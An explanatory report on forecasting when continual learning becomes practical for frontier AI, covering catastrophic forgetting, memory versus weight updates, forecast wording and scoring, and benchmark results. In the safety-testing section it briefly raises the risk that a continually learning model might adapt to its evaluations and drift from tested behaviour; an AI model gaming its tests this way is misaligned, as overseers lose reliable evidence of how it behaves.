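# Forecasting when continual learning becomes practical for frontier AI: methods, track records and the influence of hype

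## What is continual learning, and why do people try to date it?

Continual learning is the ability of an artificial intelligence (AI) system to keep improving from its own experience while people use it, retaining both what it learns and what it could already do. Human workers do this routinely. A new employee makes mistakes in the first week, learns how the office works, and is far more useful after six months than on the first day. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, have been much weaker at it. They can write software and prove theorems, but a model that has served the same customer for six months normally has the same internal parameters as on the day it started.

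Since 2025, researchers, company leaders and commentators have often named the lack of continual learning as a main gap between AI systems and human workers. Many of them have predicted when that gap will close, with dates ranging from 2026 to the mid-2030s. The dates differ partly because people disagree about how hard the problem is, and partly because they use "continual learning" to mean different technical achievements.

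### How developers train, freeze and release a model

A frontier model is a neural network, a program whose behavior depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. In pretraining, the network predicts the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents, and an algorithm adjusts the initially random weights after each batch to reduce the errors. In post-training, the developer adjusts the weights further, using human ratings or rewards for completed tasks, until the model follows instructions and refuses dangerous requests. The developer then stops changing the weights. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), an essay from Oxford Martin AIGI, an AI governance group at Oxford, divides a model's lifecycle into four steps: train, freeze, evaluate, deploy.

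During a chat, a language model uses its frozen weights to predict the next word from the conversation so far, and the program appends that word and repeats. Nothing in this loop changes the weights, so a user's praise or correction has no effect on them. A chatbot that greets a returning customer by name is reading from a separate database, as the AI news site Transformer explains in *Teaching AI to learn*. Developers do release new versions, sometimes using customer feedback, but they do so centrally, in cycles that *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) puts at weeks to months. As late as October 27, 2026, Google Research's *The sleep framework* described deployed language models as "largely static".

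### Why developers do not simply keep training

Catastrophic forgetting hinders the obvious remedy, which is to keep training the model. A network that learns something new tends to lose what it knew.

A network with two weights shows how training on a new task can undo what was learned on an earlier one. Its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where the x's are the inputs and the w's are the weights, both starting at 0. Task A is to output 2 when the input is (1, 1), and task B is to output 3 when the input is (1, 0). Standard training changes each weight in proportion to its input, so training on A raises both weights equally until w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 1. Training on B then changes only w₁, raising it to 3. The network now does B perfectly, but its answer on A has gone from 2 to 4. The weights w₁ = 3 and w₂ = −1 solve both tasks, and training on a mixture of A and B would find them. Training on B alone does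 not, because it includes no examples of A to correct the error.

Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen observed this problem in 1989. They taught a small network the addition facts involving 1, from 1 + 1 to 9 + 1, until it answered them all correctly, and then began teaching it the facts involving 2. After one round of practice on the twos, it could no longer answer the ones correctly.

People disagree about how bad the problem is in today's much larger models. The essay *What are the real problems of continual learning?* argues that it has shrunk. Developers already train language models in a series of very different stages, which could not work if each stage wiped out the one before. The essay also says that new training disrupts old knowledge less in larger networks, and that knowledge that seems lost often survives in the inner layers, where a little retraining brings it back. But Transformer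 mentions some evidence that larger language models forget more. The argument from training stages is a good one when a developer picks the data and can mix old material back in, but it applies less well to a stream of corrections from one customer. *Memory for Large Language Models*, a July 2026 survey, still lists lasting memory without full retraining among the central open problems in the design of large models.

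### Three routes to learning after release

In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (2026), Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues sort the ways a released system can adapt by where the change takes place, which can be the text the model is currently reading, external storage, or the model's weights. Suppose a small online channel uses an AI video editor for six months. In January, the owner rejects the editor's first cut and explains that the openings are too slow and that a guest's long pauses should stay in.

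With in-context learning, the editor adapts because the complaint is part of the text in front of it. This works immediately and requires no training. The second cut that afternoon is better, but the improvement lasts only until the session ends. The length of a session is limited by the context window, which holds one or two million tokens (words or pieces of words) in the models with the largest windows. When the window fills, the software usually replaces the older text with a summary, which loses some of the detail. The model also has to process the same explanations again in every new session. Chan (2026) points out in *What happens after we solve continual learning?* that the user therefore never gets to spread the cost of learning over later work.

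External memory preserves information after a session ends. The editor writes "keep the guest's pauses" in a file and reads the file before the next job. Coding agents already keep files of project notes, and Anthropic's *Memory and dreaming for self-learning agents* (2026) presents a process that checks and enriches an agent's stored memories between sessions. A person can also inspect, correct or delete a written record, which *Panini* (2026) treats as essential for reliable continual learning. This approach loses anything that nobody wrote down or that the search fails to bring up at the right moment. It can also bring up too much. In an informal test in *Prosaic Continual Learning*, the open model Kimi K2.5 kept returning to an irrelevant stored note about an apple, while Claude ignored it. Storage is cheap, but only so many notes fit in the context window, and the model must read them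 every time.

Weight updating would train the model on the editor's accepted and rejected cuts, perhaps every night. By June the channel's taste would be part of the network itself, including preferences the owner never managed to put into words, and there would be no notes to read. Catastrophic forgetting also returns with this approach, and no one can reliably find a bad lesson in the weights and remove it. Retraining all the weights is too expensive to do often, and each customer would need a separate version. A cheaper technique, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves the main weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones. According to Transformer, it works for small adjustments but not for large new skills.

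*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026), from a team at UC Berkeley and elsewhere, compared the routes by taking a small open model through three unrelated tasks in a row. Methods that only rewrote the model's instructions improved quickly on a task, then lost much of that gain when the next task began. Only one method finished all three tasks at or above its starting level, and it updated the weights while keeping the model close to its own earlier behavior. Frontier models use written notes better than a small model does, so the result is stronger evidence about how each route works than about its current limits.

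Writers disagree about which of these count as continual learning. Pacchiardi and colleagues treat all three as levels of it, while Oxford Martin AIGI reserves the term for changes to the weights. The research field has been moving toward the wider use. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift from updating weights to adapting the whole system, including notes and skill libraries. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) takes a third approach and looks at the result, whatever the mechanism. A gain from experience counts only if it survives delay and interference, can change when the world changes, and carries over to new cases. The video editor would have to remember in June what it learned in January, drop the rule about pauses if the owner's taste changed, and apply the channel's style to a kind of video it had never cut.

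### A bottleneck, or an engineering job?

The video editor comes from Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI and whose June 2025 essay did much to make continual learning a public topic. Patel (2025) had spent over a hundred hours building language-model tools for his podcast, for tasks such as tidying transcripts and picking clips, and rated the results five out of ten. The models often started out better than an average person but never improved, and he kept hiring people. He compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving written notes to the next, who must then play Charlie Parker from the notes alone. No set of notes would be good enough. He concluded that if AI progress stopped then, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear, because systems that cannot build up context can do many subtasks but cannot hold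 a job. His follow-up, *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025), added that AI companies were paying to train skills like using a web browser or a spreadsheet into their models in advance, which would be odd if a human-like learner were close.

Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, replied in his newsletter, Interconnects, that this is "a systems problem rather than a learning problem". He argued that models already pick up subtle context very fast, but hardly anyone has given them the context of a whole job. His newsletter's archive was about 500,000 tokens by one estimate, small enough to fit in the context window of models then on sale, yet he had never tried giving it to one. With longer contexts, better retrieval and more computing power, he expected systems to behave in ways nobody could distinguish from continual learning. Lambert granted that such systems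 would not learn the way people do, and that the models of 2025 were hopeless at the task without memory features, but he denied that either point would hold AI back.

Patel and Lambert disagree about whether what an experienced worker knows can be written down. Patel had seen a coding agent undo a hard-won improvement because the summary of the earlier session left out the reason for it. Lambert could answer that a fuller record would have included the reason. That reply is strong for software, where most of the relevant facts are already in writing, but weaker for skills like an editor's sense of timing. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, raised a different objection in a comment under Patel's essay. He thought some simple additional training would probably fix the models' problems with the podcast tasks, and that for most useful work something other than the inability to learn on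 the job was holding them back.

Patel's trials are now a year and a half old, and the models have changed. Ou writes in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that the newest models are the first to improve substantially over ten rounds of a board game. In a sponsor's message accompanying *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), Patel describes an agent his studio now uses, which suggests edits and proposes clips based on a file of his preferences. The message is an advertisement, so it is poor evidence of the agent's quality. The agent relies on external memory, much as Lambert had expected, and a human editor still makes the rough cut.

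### What depends on the date

The date matters to employers because an AI system that keeps learning would be closer to a colleague than to a tool that someone must brief afresh each time. The economic effect could also be larger than that of one employee who learns, because copies of a model can pool what they learn. A lesson that one copy learns while editing for one channel could reach every other copy at once. For this reason, Patel expects the value of AI systems to jump suddenly, and thinks a model that pools its learning might soon become a superintelligence. Greenblatt cautioned that the change might be slower if this kind of learning takes a lot of computing power.

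People get better at AI research through practice. The series *Implications of continual learning for LLM agents* gives this as the basic reason to expect companies to pursue continual learning, since better AI researchers would speed up everything else. In September 2026, Patel asked Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, what technical obstacle might keep the world of 2036 from being radically transformed, and Millidge's answer included a failure to solve continual learning. But the same series says that major advances may not need a breakthrough in continual learning, and the theorems that models with frozen weights have proved since then support that view.

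Safety testing depends more directly on the date. Developers and government institutes test a model before release on the assumption that customers will get the model they tested. Oxford Martin AIGI considers a coding assistant that updates its weights from daily use. Users who push back against a refusal often have honest reasons, so the assistant slowly learns to refuse less, without anyone attacking it. After six months, the original test results no longer describe the model in use. Repeating the tests after every update would be very expensive, and Chan warns that a model that keeps learning might adapt to the tests. Notes and stored memories can also shift behavior, so Pacchiardi and colleagues want evaluators to start tracking how systems change over time now, using the memory features already in use. Regulators and testers need years to develop such methods, and a forecast gives them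 some idea of how long they have.

### What a forecast of a date means

A probability forecast states how likely a forecaster thinks an event is, such as a 30% chance that continual learning, in some defined sense, will arrive by the end of 2029. If the forecaster is well calibrated, about three in ten of the events they put at 30% will happen.

Forecasters often summarize such numbers with a median date, by which they think the event is as likely as not to have happened. Patel described his as the dates at which he would take "a 50/50 bet", and he gave 2032 for an AI that learns on the job as well as a person does. Readers can easily mistake a median for the earliest plausible date. Suppose one forecaster gives 10% by the end of 2027, 30% by the end of 2029, 50% by the end of 2032 and 80% by the end of 2045, with the last 20% for later or never. Another gives 2% by the end of 2029, 50% by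 the end of 2032 and 95% by the end of 2035. Both have a median of 2032, but the first thinks arrival before 2030 is 15 times as likely as the second does. The median also isn't necessarily the most likely year. If the first forecaster spreads the probability evenly within each period, the most likely single years are 2027, 2028 and 2029, at 10% each. Patel stressed that his distributions were very wide, and that superhuman AI as early as 2028 was plausible enough to be worth preparing for.

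## How can "continual learning is solved" be worded and scored as a forecast?

People can score a forecast only if they agree afterwards on whether the event happened. Forecasting sites therefore give each question resolution criteria, the written rules for deciding the outcome. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, a blog column on prediction markets, calls them "the small print". In one market on whether Iran's Supreme Leader would lose power, the rules also covered his being "prevented from fulfilling his duties", which, read literally, might include missing a key meeting because he was stuck in an elevator.

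"Solved" leaves far more room for argument. The *FAQ* of Metaculus, a site that collects and scores probability forecasts, describes a question about when a fusion reactor would reach "ignition". The site had to void it because the word's meaning depends on the researchers, the fusion method and what counts as energy going in and coming out. Continual learning has the same problem, and small changes in wording change the forecasts a lot. In a 2026 survey of AI safety researchers, one respondent gave a 40% chance of widespread use within three years, but would have said 65% for working prototypes.

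### Five wordings in use

Patel (2025), in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, gave 2032 as his even-odds date for an AI that learns on the job "as easily, organically, seamlessly, and quickly as a human", in any white-collar work. This wording specifies the result and leaves the mechanism open. It is also extremely demanding, since a single office profession in which the AI learned more slowly than people would be enough for a No. Patel didn't say which human he had in mind, or how anyone would measure "organically". A product launch alone would not settle the forecast, because he expected a "broken early version" to come first. In December 2025 he predicted that AI companies would probably release something in 2026 that they called continual learning, with human-level ability perhaps another five to ten years away.

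The 2026 survey defined an effective continual learner as one that receives lasting updates while in use, learns new capabilities efficiently from them, and does not catastrophically forget old ones. Each condition is a matter of degree, but the definition sets no thresholds. In two comments on the survey, respondents objected that the wording seemed to require changes to the weights, although the organizers now also count stored memories and tools. Another respondent thought the definition was too loose to forecast. The condition about forgetting also needs a limit, because people get rusty at skills they don't use and would fail a strict reading.

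Manifold is a website where users write questions and trade on the answers with play money, so the price of a Yes serves as the traders' joint probability. Manifold's *Will there by a major breakthrough in LLM continual learning before 2027?* stood at 40% on October 29, 2025, with about a dozen traders. (LLM stands for large language model.) Its rules set four conditions:

1. Models must get better at learning from context while in use, for example by losing less accuracy on long texts or by learning more from their mistakes during a task.
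2. The advance must be major and conceptual, which rules out improvement through scale alone.
3. It must apply to general language models and not just to a narrow problem.
4. It must have wide acceptance and be available in models that the public can use. An impressive paper is not enough.

Nothing here requires lasting improvement. If a new idea made models much better at reading very long documents, the answer could be Yes even if the models forgot everything at the end of each session.

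Another market, Manifold's *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?*, lists many possible events, including "a significant advance in continual learning". Its creator explained in December 2025 that the model should remember facts or skills over a long period "like a human". It should also avoid the egregious memory errors then common in the AI Village, a public project in which AI agents pursue open-ended goals. The creator settles unclear cases by "best judgement" and plans to resolve the whole list around January 1, 2027. The rules give no numerical threshold. In the comments, one trader asked how high scores would have to be, on a benchmark mentioned as possible evidence, for continual learning to count as achieved.

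Manifold's *Will a top-10 LMArena model have weight-based online learning by 2028?* is about the mechanism instead. LMArena ranks chatbots by users' votes. The question resolves Yes only if a model that reaches the top ten has a publicly available version that updates its weights automatically during or after users' sessions, with each update building on earlier ones. Notes, retrieved documents and long context windows don't count. Oxford Martin AIGI uses the same narrow meaning of continual learning. The rules set no minimum for how much the model must improve at any task.

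The creator of this market tightened the rules after trading had begun. In December 2025 Manifold showed only three conditions and a price of 36%. In January 2026 the creator noticed that Google already let customers train small LoRA add-ons for its Gemini 2.5 models, which arguably met those conditions. After a discussion with traders, the creator added that updates must be automatic and cumulative. The price on May 9, 2026 was 57%. This later price is for a different question that is harder to satisfy, so the 21-point difference does not directly measure a rise in confidence. Metaculus strongly discourages changes to a question after it opens, because people have already made forecasts under the old terms.

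Manifold's *Will a top-10 LMArena model have weight-based online learning by 2027?* has the same five conditions and the same cutoff, January 1, 2028, as this market. It stood at 25% in March 2026, with three traders. Its wording has a smaller problem, which is that anyone who read only the title could have thought the deadline was a year earlier. Metaculus tells question writers to use "before" with a date instead of "by", and defines it as before midnight UTC at the start of that date.

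### One agent under all five

Suppose a company's accounts department uses an AI agent to process invoices. The agent's weights never change. Whenever someone corrects it, the agent writes the lesson into a skill file, a short document of instructions that it loads for similar jobs. After six months, its skill files cover the oddities of most suppliers, and it makes a third as many errors as in its first week. People could agree on all of this and still disagree about whether it counts as continual learning.

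| Wording | Does the agent count? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Patel's bet | No | It has learned one job, and the bet covers all white-collar work |
| Three-part survey definition | Probably, if files count as updates | Whether it learns efficiently and keeps old lessons |
| Manifold, major breakthrough | Probably not | The advance must be conceptual |
| Manifold, 2026 list | Probably | The creator's view of its memory errors |
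| Manifold, weight-based learning | No | Files do not change the weights |

The part of the survey definition about forgetting is hard to apply here because an agent with frozen weights can't lose abilities the way a retrained network does, but its files can lose knowledge. In *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) had six models rewrite expert-written skill files thirty times, without any tasks or feedback to show whether a rewrite helped. When the same models then used the rewritten files on 87 practical tasks, their pass rate fell by about 15 percentage points on average. On a test of medical calculations, they scored 78.7% with the rewritten files and 81.1% with no file. The rewritten files kept 84% of the content that a model reliably wrote when given only the topic, but only 23% of the content that it never wrote without the expert.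 The invoice agent would be most at risk of losing a line such as one supplier's unusual discount rule, which is the kind of thing it needed to learn.

The invoice agent does get corrections, so it might avoid this decline. Tests of files that agents write for themselves have had mixed results. In *SkillsBench* (2026), three agents scored 8 to 12 points lower with their own files than with none. But in *MUSE-Autoskill* (2026), a system built to create, evaluate and manage its own skills raised its score from 74.9% to 85.2% on the tasks those skills covered. *FinSkillBench* (2026), which tests agents on investment tasks, notes that self-written skills may be more useful when the agent can keep, test and correct them over many episodes. Its one-attempt design does not measure this. The department would have to check the agent's memory directly by giving it January's difficult invoices again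 in June.

The breakthrough market would probably exclude the agent because skill files are a simple and familiar idea. Guo and colleagues report that public repositories held millions of them within a year of the format's introduction. A market creator who took "conceptual" seriously could answer No even if agents like this one were running accounts departments everywhere.

Conversely, a top-ten chatbot could update its weights after every session yet learn little more than its users' favorite phrases. It would satisfy the weight-based market but fall far short of Patel's standard, so it would be a mistake to quote that market's 57% as the chance of an AI employee before 2028.

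### From a probability to a score

Once a question has a clear outcome, a scoring rule can turn each forecast into a number. The most common one is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who says 40% scores (0.4 − 1)² = 0.36 if the event happens and (0.4 − 0)² = 0.16 if it doesn't. A 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way.

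Squaring the error gives forecasters a reason to state what they believe. If the true chance is q, the expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which simplifies to q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The first term comes from chance, so no forecaster can reduce it, and the second is zero only when p equals q. If the score were the unsquared distance between p and the outcome, forecasters would gain by exaggerating. With a true chance of 70%, they would do best on average by saying 100%.

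The logarithmic score is −ln p, where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. The 40% forecast scores 0.92 if the event happens and 0.51 if it doesn't. This rule differs most from the Brier score for confident mistakes. If one person gives an event a 1% chance, another gives it 0.1%, and it happens, their Brier scores are nearly the same, 0.98 and 0.998, but their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 6.9. A forecaster who gave it 0% gets an infinitely bad logarithmic score that no later forecasts can offset, which is a good reason not to call continual learning impossible by some date.

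Calibration alone is a weaker test, because a forecaster can pass it without knowing much. For *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write 1,499 questions about current events, of which 29% resolved as Yes. A forecaster who put 29% on every question would have been almost perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of about 0.21. Gemini 3 Pro did better, scoring 0.134, because it also gave higher probabilities, on average, to the events that happened.

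### Scoring a whole range of dates

A forecast of a date contains many probabilities, and scoring only the median ignores most of them. One option is to turn the forecast into yes-or-no questions with different deadlines and average the Brier scores. Including every possible deadline gives the continuous ranked probability score. Another option is to take the logarithmic score of the probability the forecaster gave to the year in which the event happened.

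The two forecasters described earlier, one with a wide forecast and one with a narrow one, show the difference. For the ends of 2029, 2032 and 2035, the wide forecast gives 30%, 50% and 57% (the last figure assumes the probability is spread evenly within each period), and the narrow one gives 2%, 50% and 95%. If the milestone arrives in 2029, all three answers are Yes, and the wide forecast scores (0.49 + 0.25 + 0.19) / 3 = 0.31. The other scores in the table are calculated the same way.

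| Year of arrival | Average Brier score, wide | Average Brier score, narrow | Logarithmic score, wide | Logarithmic score, narrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 0.31 | 0.40 | 2.3 | 5.0 |
| 2034 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 3.8 | 1.9 |

The wide forecast scores better under both methods if the milestone arrives early, and the narrow one scores better if it arrives in 2034. The averaged Brier score gives partial credit for a near miss, such as putting almost all the probability on 2030 when the milestone arrives in 2031, but the logarithmic score for single years does not.

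Either way, the forecast needs to allow for "later or never". Metaculus does this with open-ended ranges, and its question about when SpaceX's Super Heavy booster would first fly resolved as later than March 29, 2022, the last date on the scale. A series of deadlines also lets scoring begin before the milestone is reached. If it hasn't been reached by the end of 2029, the wide forecast scores 0.09 on that deadline and the narrow one 0.0004.

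### How little one milestone teaches

Suppose the true chance of an event is 70%. Ana says 70% and Ben says 60%. If the event happens, Ana scores 0.09 and Ben 0.16, so Ana is ahead by 0.07. If it doesn't, Ana scores 0.49 and Ben 0.36, so she is behind by 0.13. Her average lead per question is

0.7 × 0.07 − 0.3 × 0.13 = 0.049 − 0.039 = 0.01.

This agrees with the formula above, since (0.6 − 0.7)² is also 0.01. On a single question, Ben beats her 30% of the time even though her forecast is exactly right.

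To see how many questions it takes to tell them apart, compare the lead with its random variation. The two possible results, +0.07 and −0.13, are 0.20 apart, so the standard deviation on one question is 0.20 × √(0.7 × 0.3) = 0.0917. Over n independent questions, the standard error of the average lead is 0.0917 / √n. For a lead of 0.01 to equal two standard errors,

√n = 2 × 0.0917 / 0.01 = 18.3, and so n = 336.

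That is about 340 questions, and even then luck would push Ana's measured lead below two standard errors about half the time. Bosse and colleagues use the same pair of probabilities to explain why testing forecasters takes so many questions. Each forecast is a probability, but it can be compared with only one outcome.

Nobody could collect 340 independent questions about continual learning. Asking separately about 2027, 2028 and 2029, or trading in all the Manifold markets above, adds scores but little information, because the answers depend on much of the same research. A fair test of people who forecast this milestone therefore has to include their forecasts of other events.

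A single outcome can still be informative when forecasters disagree strongly. The wide forecast gives a 30% chance of arrival by the end of 2029, and the narrow one gives 2%, so an arrival by then would favor the wide forecast by 15 to 1. No arrival would favor the narrow forecast by only 0.98 / 0.70, or 1.4 to 1. An early arrival would therefore count heavily against a confident skeptic, but a few years without one would barely count against someone who had given an early date a modest chance.

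### A model question

A good forecasting question on continual learning needs a threshold, acceptable evidence, a judge, a deadline and a fallback. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) offers a starting point for the threshold. It has 120 tasks from professional work, each with five assignments, or levels. An agent must pass one level to unlock the next, and later levels build on earlier ones. All the systems tested so far kept their weights frozen but could carry notes and skills forward. The best of them, Claude Code with the model Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the levels and finished all five in 23.3% of the tasks, so the threshold could be set above what any tested system has achieved.

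A high pass rate alone would be the wrong threshold, because a more capable model passes more levels without learning anything along the way. The question should use the gain from experience. The exam makes that possible, since testers can start an agent at any level and supply the files it needs. A fresh copy of the same system can then attempt the fifth level without having done the first four. A question built on this comparison could read as follows:

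> Before January 1, 2030 (00:00 UTC), will an AI system that any business can buy improve from experience and keep the improvement? For a Yes, the system must work through all 120 tasks of the Continual Learning Exam in sequence, with feedback after a failed submission and one chance to resubmit. It must reach the fifth level in at least 60 tasks and, on those tasks, pass that level at least 20 percentage points more often than fresh copies that have the supporting files but no experience. When it retakes all 120 first levels at the end, its pass rate must be at most 5 percentage points below the original one. All figures are averages over five runs with the tasks in different orders. Any mechanism counts, including notes, skill files and weight updates. An evaluator independent of the developer must publish the results and full logs. Three named researchers with no stake in the question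 judge the outcome by majority vote and publish their reasons. The system must be on sale, and the test complete, before January 1, 2030. If no system has met the threshold by December 1, 2029, the question's sponsor pays for a test of the three systems with the best published results on the exam. If none of them meets it, the answer is No. If the exam becomes unusable, the judges choose a replacement that also compares experienced systems with fresh copies, or annul the question if none exists.

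Another writer could reasonably choose different numbers, but these are not arbitrary. With 60 tasks and pass rates near one half, the standard error of the difference in a single run is √(0.25/60 + 0.25/60), or about 9 points, so a gap of 20 points is unlikely to be luck. The repeated runs come from *Continual Learning Bench* (2026), which averages five runs, potentially with the tasks in different orders, because task order can affect the result. The retake comes after all the other work because new lessons might damage old ones, while time alone does not change a stored file or a frozen weight.

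The sponsor's test gives the question a definite way to resolve No. Metaculus had to annul a question about whether any prediction market would cause users to lose a million dollars, because showing that it hadn't happened would have taken an absurd amount of research. Forecasters who notice that a question has no practical way to resolve No will raise their probability of Yes, because the only other likely result is an annulment, which isn't scored.

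Missing evidence is also a common problem. Bosse and colleagues estimate that about 8% of Metaculus questions are annulled. An expert who checked 100 of the team's AI-written questions found three that needed annulment, all because the necessary data were unavailable. In one case, a US government shutdown had stopped the data collection. A benchmark may well disappear or go out of date within three years, so the replacement rule matters.

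Another risk is that developers will train models on the exam's tasks, which its makers suggest doing. This would also raise the pass rate of the fresh copies and shrink the gap that the question measures. Leaked tasks are therefore more likely to produce a false No than a false Yes. Using a set of unpublished tasks would reduce the problem.

A Yes would still mean much less than a win for Patel's bet, since five linked assignments fall far short of six months in a job. Forecasters who care about the mechanism could answer the question twice, once as written and once with only weight updates allowed. Someone who gave 70% to the first version and 25% to the second would expect notes and skill files to meet the criteria before weight updates do, or to be enough by themselves.

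## How much do current systems learn from experience?

Frontier models became clearly better at learning from experience during 2026. In July, leading models played a complex board game thirty times without improving. Before the end of the year, the newest models improved almost as much as people did over ten games. All of them learned through notes and the text in their context windows, with their weights frozen. Published experiments on weight updating mostly use far smaller models. No public test comes close to six months in a job.

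### Separating learning from ability

A high score does not prove that a system is learning, and neither does a rising one, because the later tasks may simply be easier. The designers of *Continual Learning Bench* therefore run every system twice on the same sequence of tasks. In one run it keeps its past experience, and in the other it starts fresh each time. The gain on task t is

gₜ = (reward with experience)ₜ − (reward without experience)ₜ.

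Whatever makes a task hard for that system affects both terms, so the difference shows what the experience contributed.

In one of the benchmark's six domains, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of Amazon product reviews. The designers gave the tables obscure names and stored prices in cents for electronics but in dollars for other goods. For each question, the agent may make up to 15 exploratory queries, and its reward is the fraction of those queries it leaves unused. An agent that remembers how the database works needs fewer queries. Halfway through, the designers rename tables and reformat columns, so some of what the agent has learned is no longer true.

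Suppose an agent needs 12 queries per question when it starts fresh, for a reward of 3/15 = 0.20, and 9 queries when it can use its experience, for a reward of 6/15 = 0.40. The raw gain is 0.20. To compare domains with different kinds of reward, the designers divide the gain by the largest gain that was possible. If the maximum reward is 1, the normalized gain is

(0.40 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20) = 0.25.

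The agent has achieved a quarter of the possible improvement. The best system averaged about the same across all six domains, which also include software engineering, poker, radio monitoring, and forecasting of sales and disease outbreaks.

The designers tested models from the first half of 2026 with several kinds of memory. The simplest setup keeps the full history in the context window. In the notepad setup, the model keeps its own notes. Mem0 automatically extracts memories and retrieves the most relevant ones, and ACE maintains a "playbook" that it updates after each task. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, summarizes its history as the history grows.

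| Model and memory | Normalized gain (95% interval) | Cost of a full run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, full history | 25.4% ± 3.6 | $30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Code | 23.9% ± 5.7 | $39 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, notepad | 18.2% ± 3.4 | $32 |
| GPT-5.4, full history | 20.1% ± 9.1 | $18 |
| GPT-5.4, Mem0 | 20.2% ± 5.9 | $18 |
| GPT-5.4, ACE | 8.6% ± 2.5 | $63 |
| GPT-5.4, notepad | 7.8% ± 3.0 | $14 |
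| Gemini 3.1 Pro, full history | 6.2% ± 3.8 | $15 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, notepad | 9.4% ± 3.0 | $13 |

The extra memory software of early 2026 seems to have added little and sometimes done harm. The designers go further and conclude that plain in-context learning outperforms dedicated memory systems. That is true for Sonnet 4.6, but with GPT-5.4, Mem0 tied with the full history, and with Gemini 3.1 Pro the notepad came out slightly ahead, within the margin of error. The test also favors the full history because each sequence has only tens of tasks, so much more of the record fits in the context window than would fit after six months of work.

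More capable models did not necessarily learn better. Claude Opus 4.7, which is larger and more expensive than Sonnet 4.6, gained 19.5% with its full history, though the two models' margins of error overlap.

### What the systems learned, and what they missed

Results differed greatly between domains, which the average does not show. In sales forecasting, the best system improved by its third task and stayed better. In radio monitoring, it steadily built a map of the channels in use. Transmitters in that task go silent for long stretches, so an agent that sees only the current scan will miss some, while one with a record of earlier scans can keep listing them. Much of the gain in radio monitoring may therefore come from good record-keeping, which is useful but far from acquiring a skill.

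In poker, software engineering and the disease studies, the same system did about as well without its experience as with it. Experts had confirmed that the disease studies contained a learnable pattern, but misleading correlations seem to have thrown every system off. The designers often saw agents settle on a wrong belief early and keep it even after feedback showed that their answers were wrong, a problem that better memory alone would not fix.

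The designers also studied changes in the environment by separating the gain on the first task after a change, which must come from older experience, from the gain on later tasks, when the agent can learn the new conditions. Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad carried over the most from before a change, but adapted less well afterwards. GPT-5.4 with its full history carried over almost nothing. Its gain came from repeated practice under the same conditions, and its performance fell whenever they changed.

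Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 still hold the top places on the leaderboard on the website of Snorkel AI, which helped build the benchmark. The same page lists Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra at the top of another benchmark, so the most likely explanation is that nobody has submitted the newer models to this one. The 25% is best read as a measurement of early 2026 systems.

### Playing one board game over and over

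Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, has tested newer models on *Earthborne Rangers*, a card-based board game about exploring a wilderness. The game is obscure enough that models are unlikely to have memorized good strategies in training. Epoch uses the introductory part, which has 21 objectives and takes an experienced person two to four hours. The models receive the rules, a card database and a map, and they can keep notes from one game to the next.

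Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 1, 2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on up to 30 games each. The researchers told the models that only the last fifth would count, leaving the earlier games free for experiments. Scores stayed roughly flat, far below an expert human's 20 objectives. Models had improved modestly over the previous year, but only because they played better from the start.

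The agents played badly in a way that practice should have corrected. Damage in this game, called "fatigue", removes cards from the player's deck, and a game day ends when the deck is empty. An expert loses about 0.6 cards to fatigue per round and lasts about 15 rounds a day. A random player loses 3.5 cards per round and lasts about 5 rounds. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 lost 2.1 cards per round and lasted fewer than 8 rounds. The agents also experimented too little. By a coarse count there are 32 types of deck, and a good deck can score twice as much as a bad one, yet the agents used their most common type in at least half of their practice games.

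Epoch then gave the models a strategy guide written by an experienced player, and they completed only 2 to 3.5 more objectives. A more detailed guide later had a larger effect. The models' own poor notes were therefore only part of the problem, and they also had trouble applying good advice.

### From no improvement to a measurable gain

Later in July, Epoch began measuring a "learning score", which works like the gain in *Continual Learning Bench*. The researchers take an agent's better score from the last two of ten games and subtract its better score from a separate two-game run, in which they tell it to do as well as it can immediately. At the end of July, the learning scores were negative or indistinguishable from zero. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* reports that by October, Claude Opus 5.5 had completed 5 more objectives with ten games than with two in one experimental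 setting, and other frontier models had gained 2 to 3.

To compare the models with people, Epoch recruited 15 participants from the researchers' personal and professional networks between mid-July and mid-August. Their experience with the game varied. They played a text version that gave them the same information as the agents. Epoch paid them $30 an hour for up to 60 hours, with a bonus for completing 10 objectives ("better than AI") and a larger one for 15 ("expert performance"). Two dropped out early. The best participant completed all 21 objectives. The 13 who remained are a useful comparison group, but not a sample of the general public or of professional workers.

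GPT-6 Astra then made the original scores much less informative. Epoch AI reported on October 7 that the model got a perfect score in over half its attempts by exploiting a single overpowered card, which let it avoid much of the game's planning around fatigue and travel. Earlier models had used the card but hadn't worked out how to exploit it fully. The best human participant had also relied on it.

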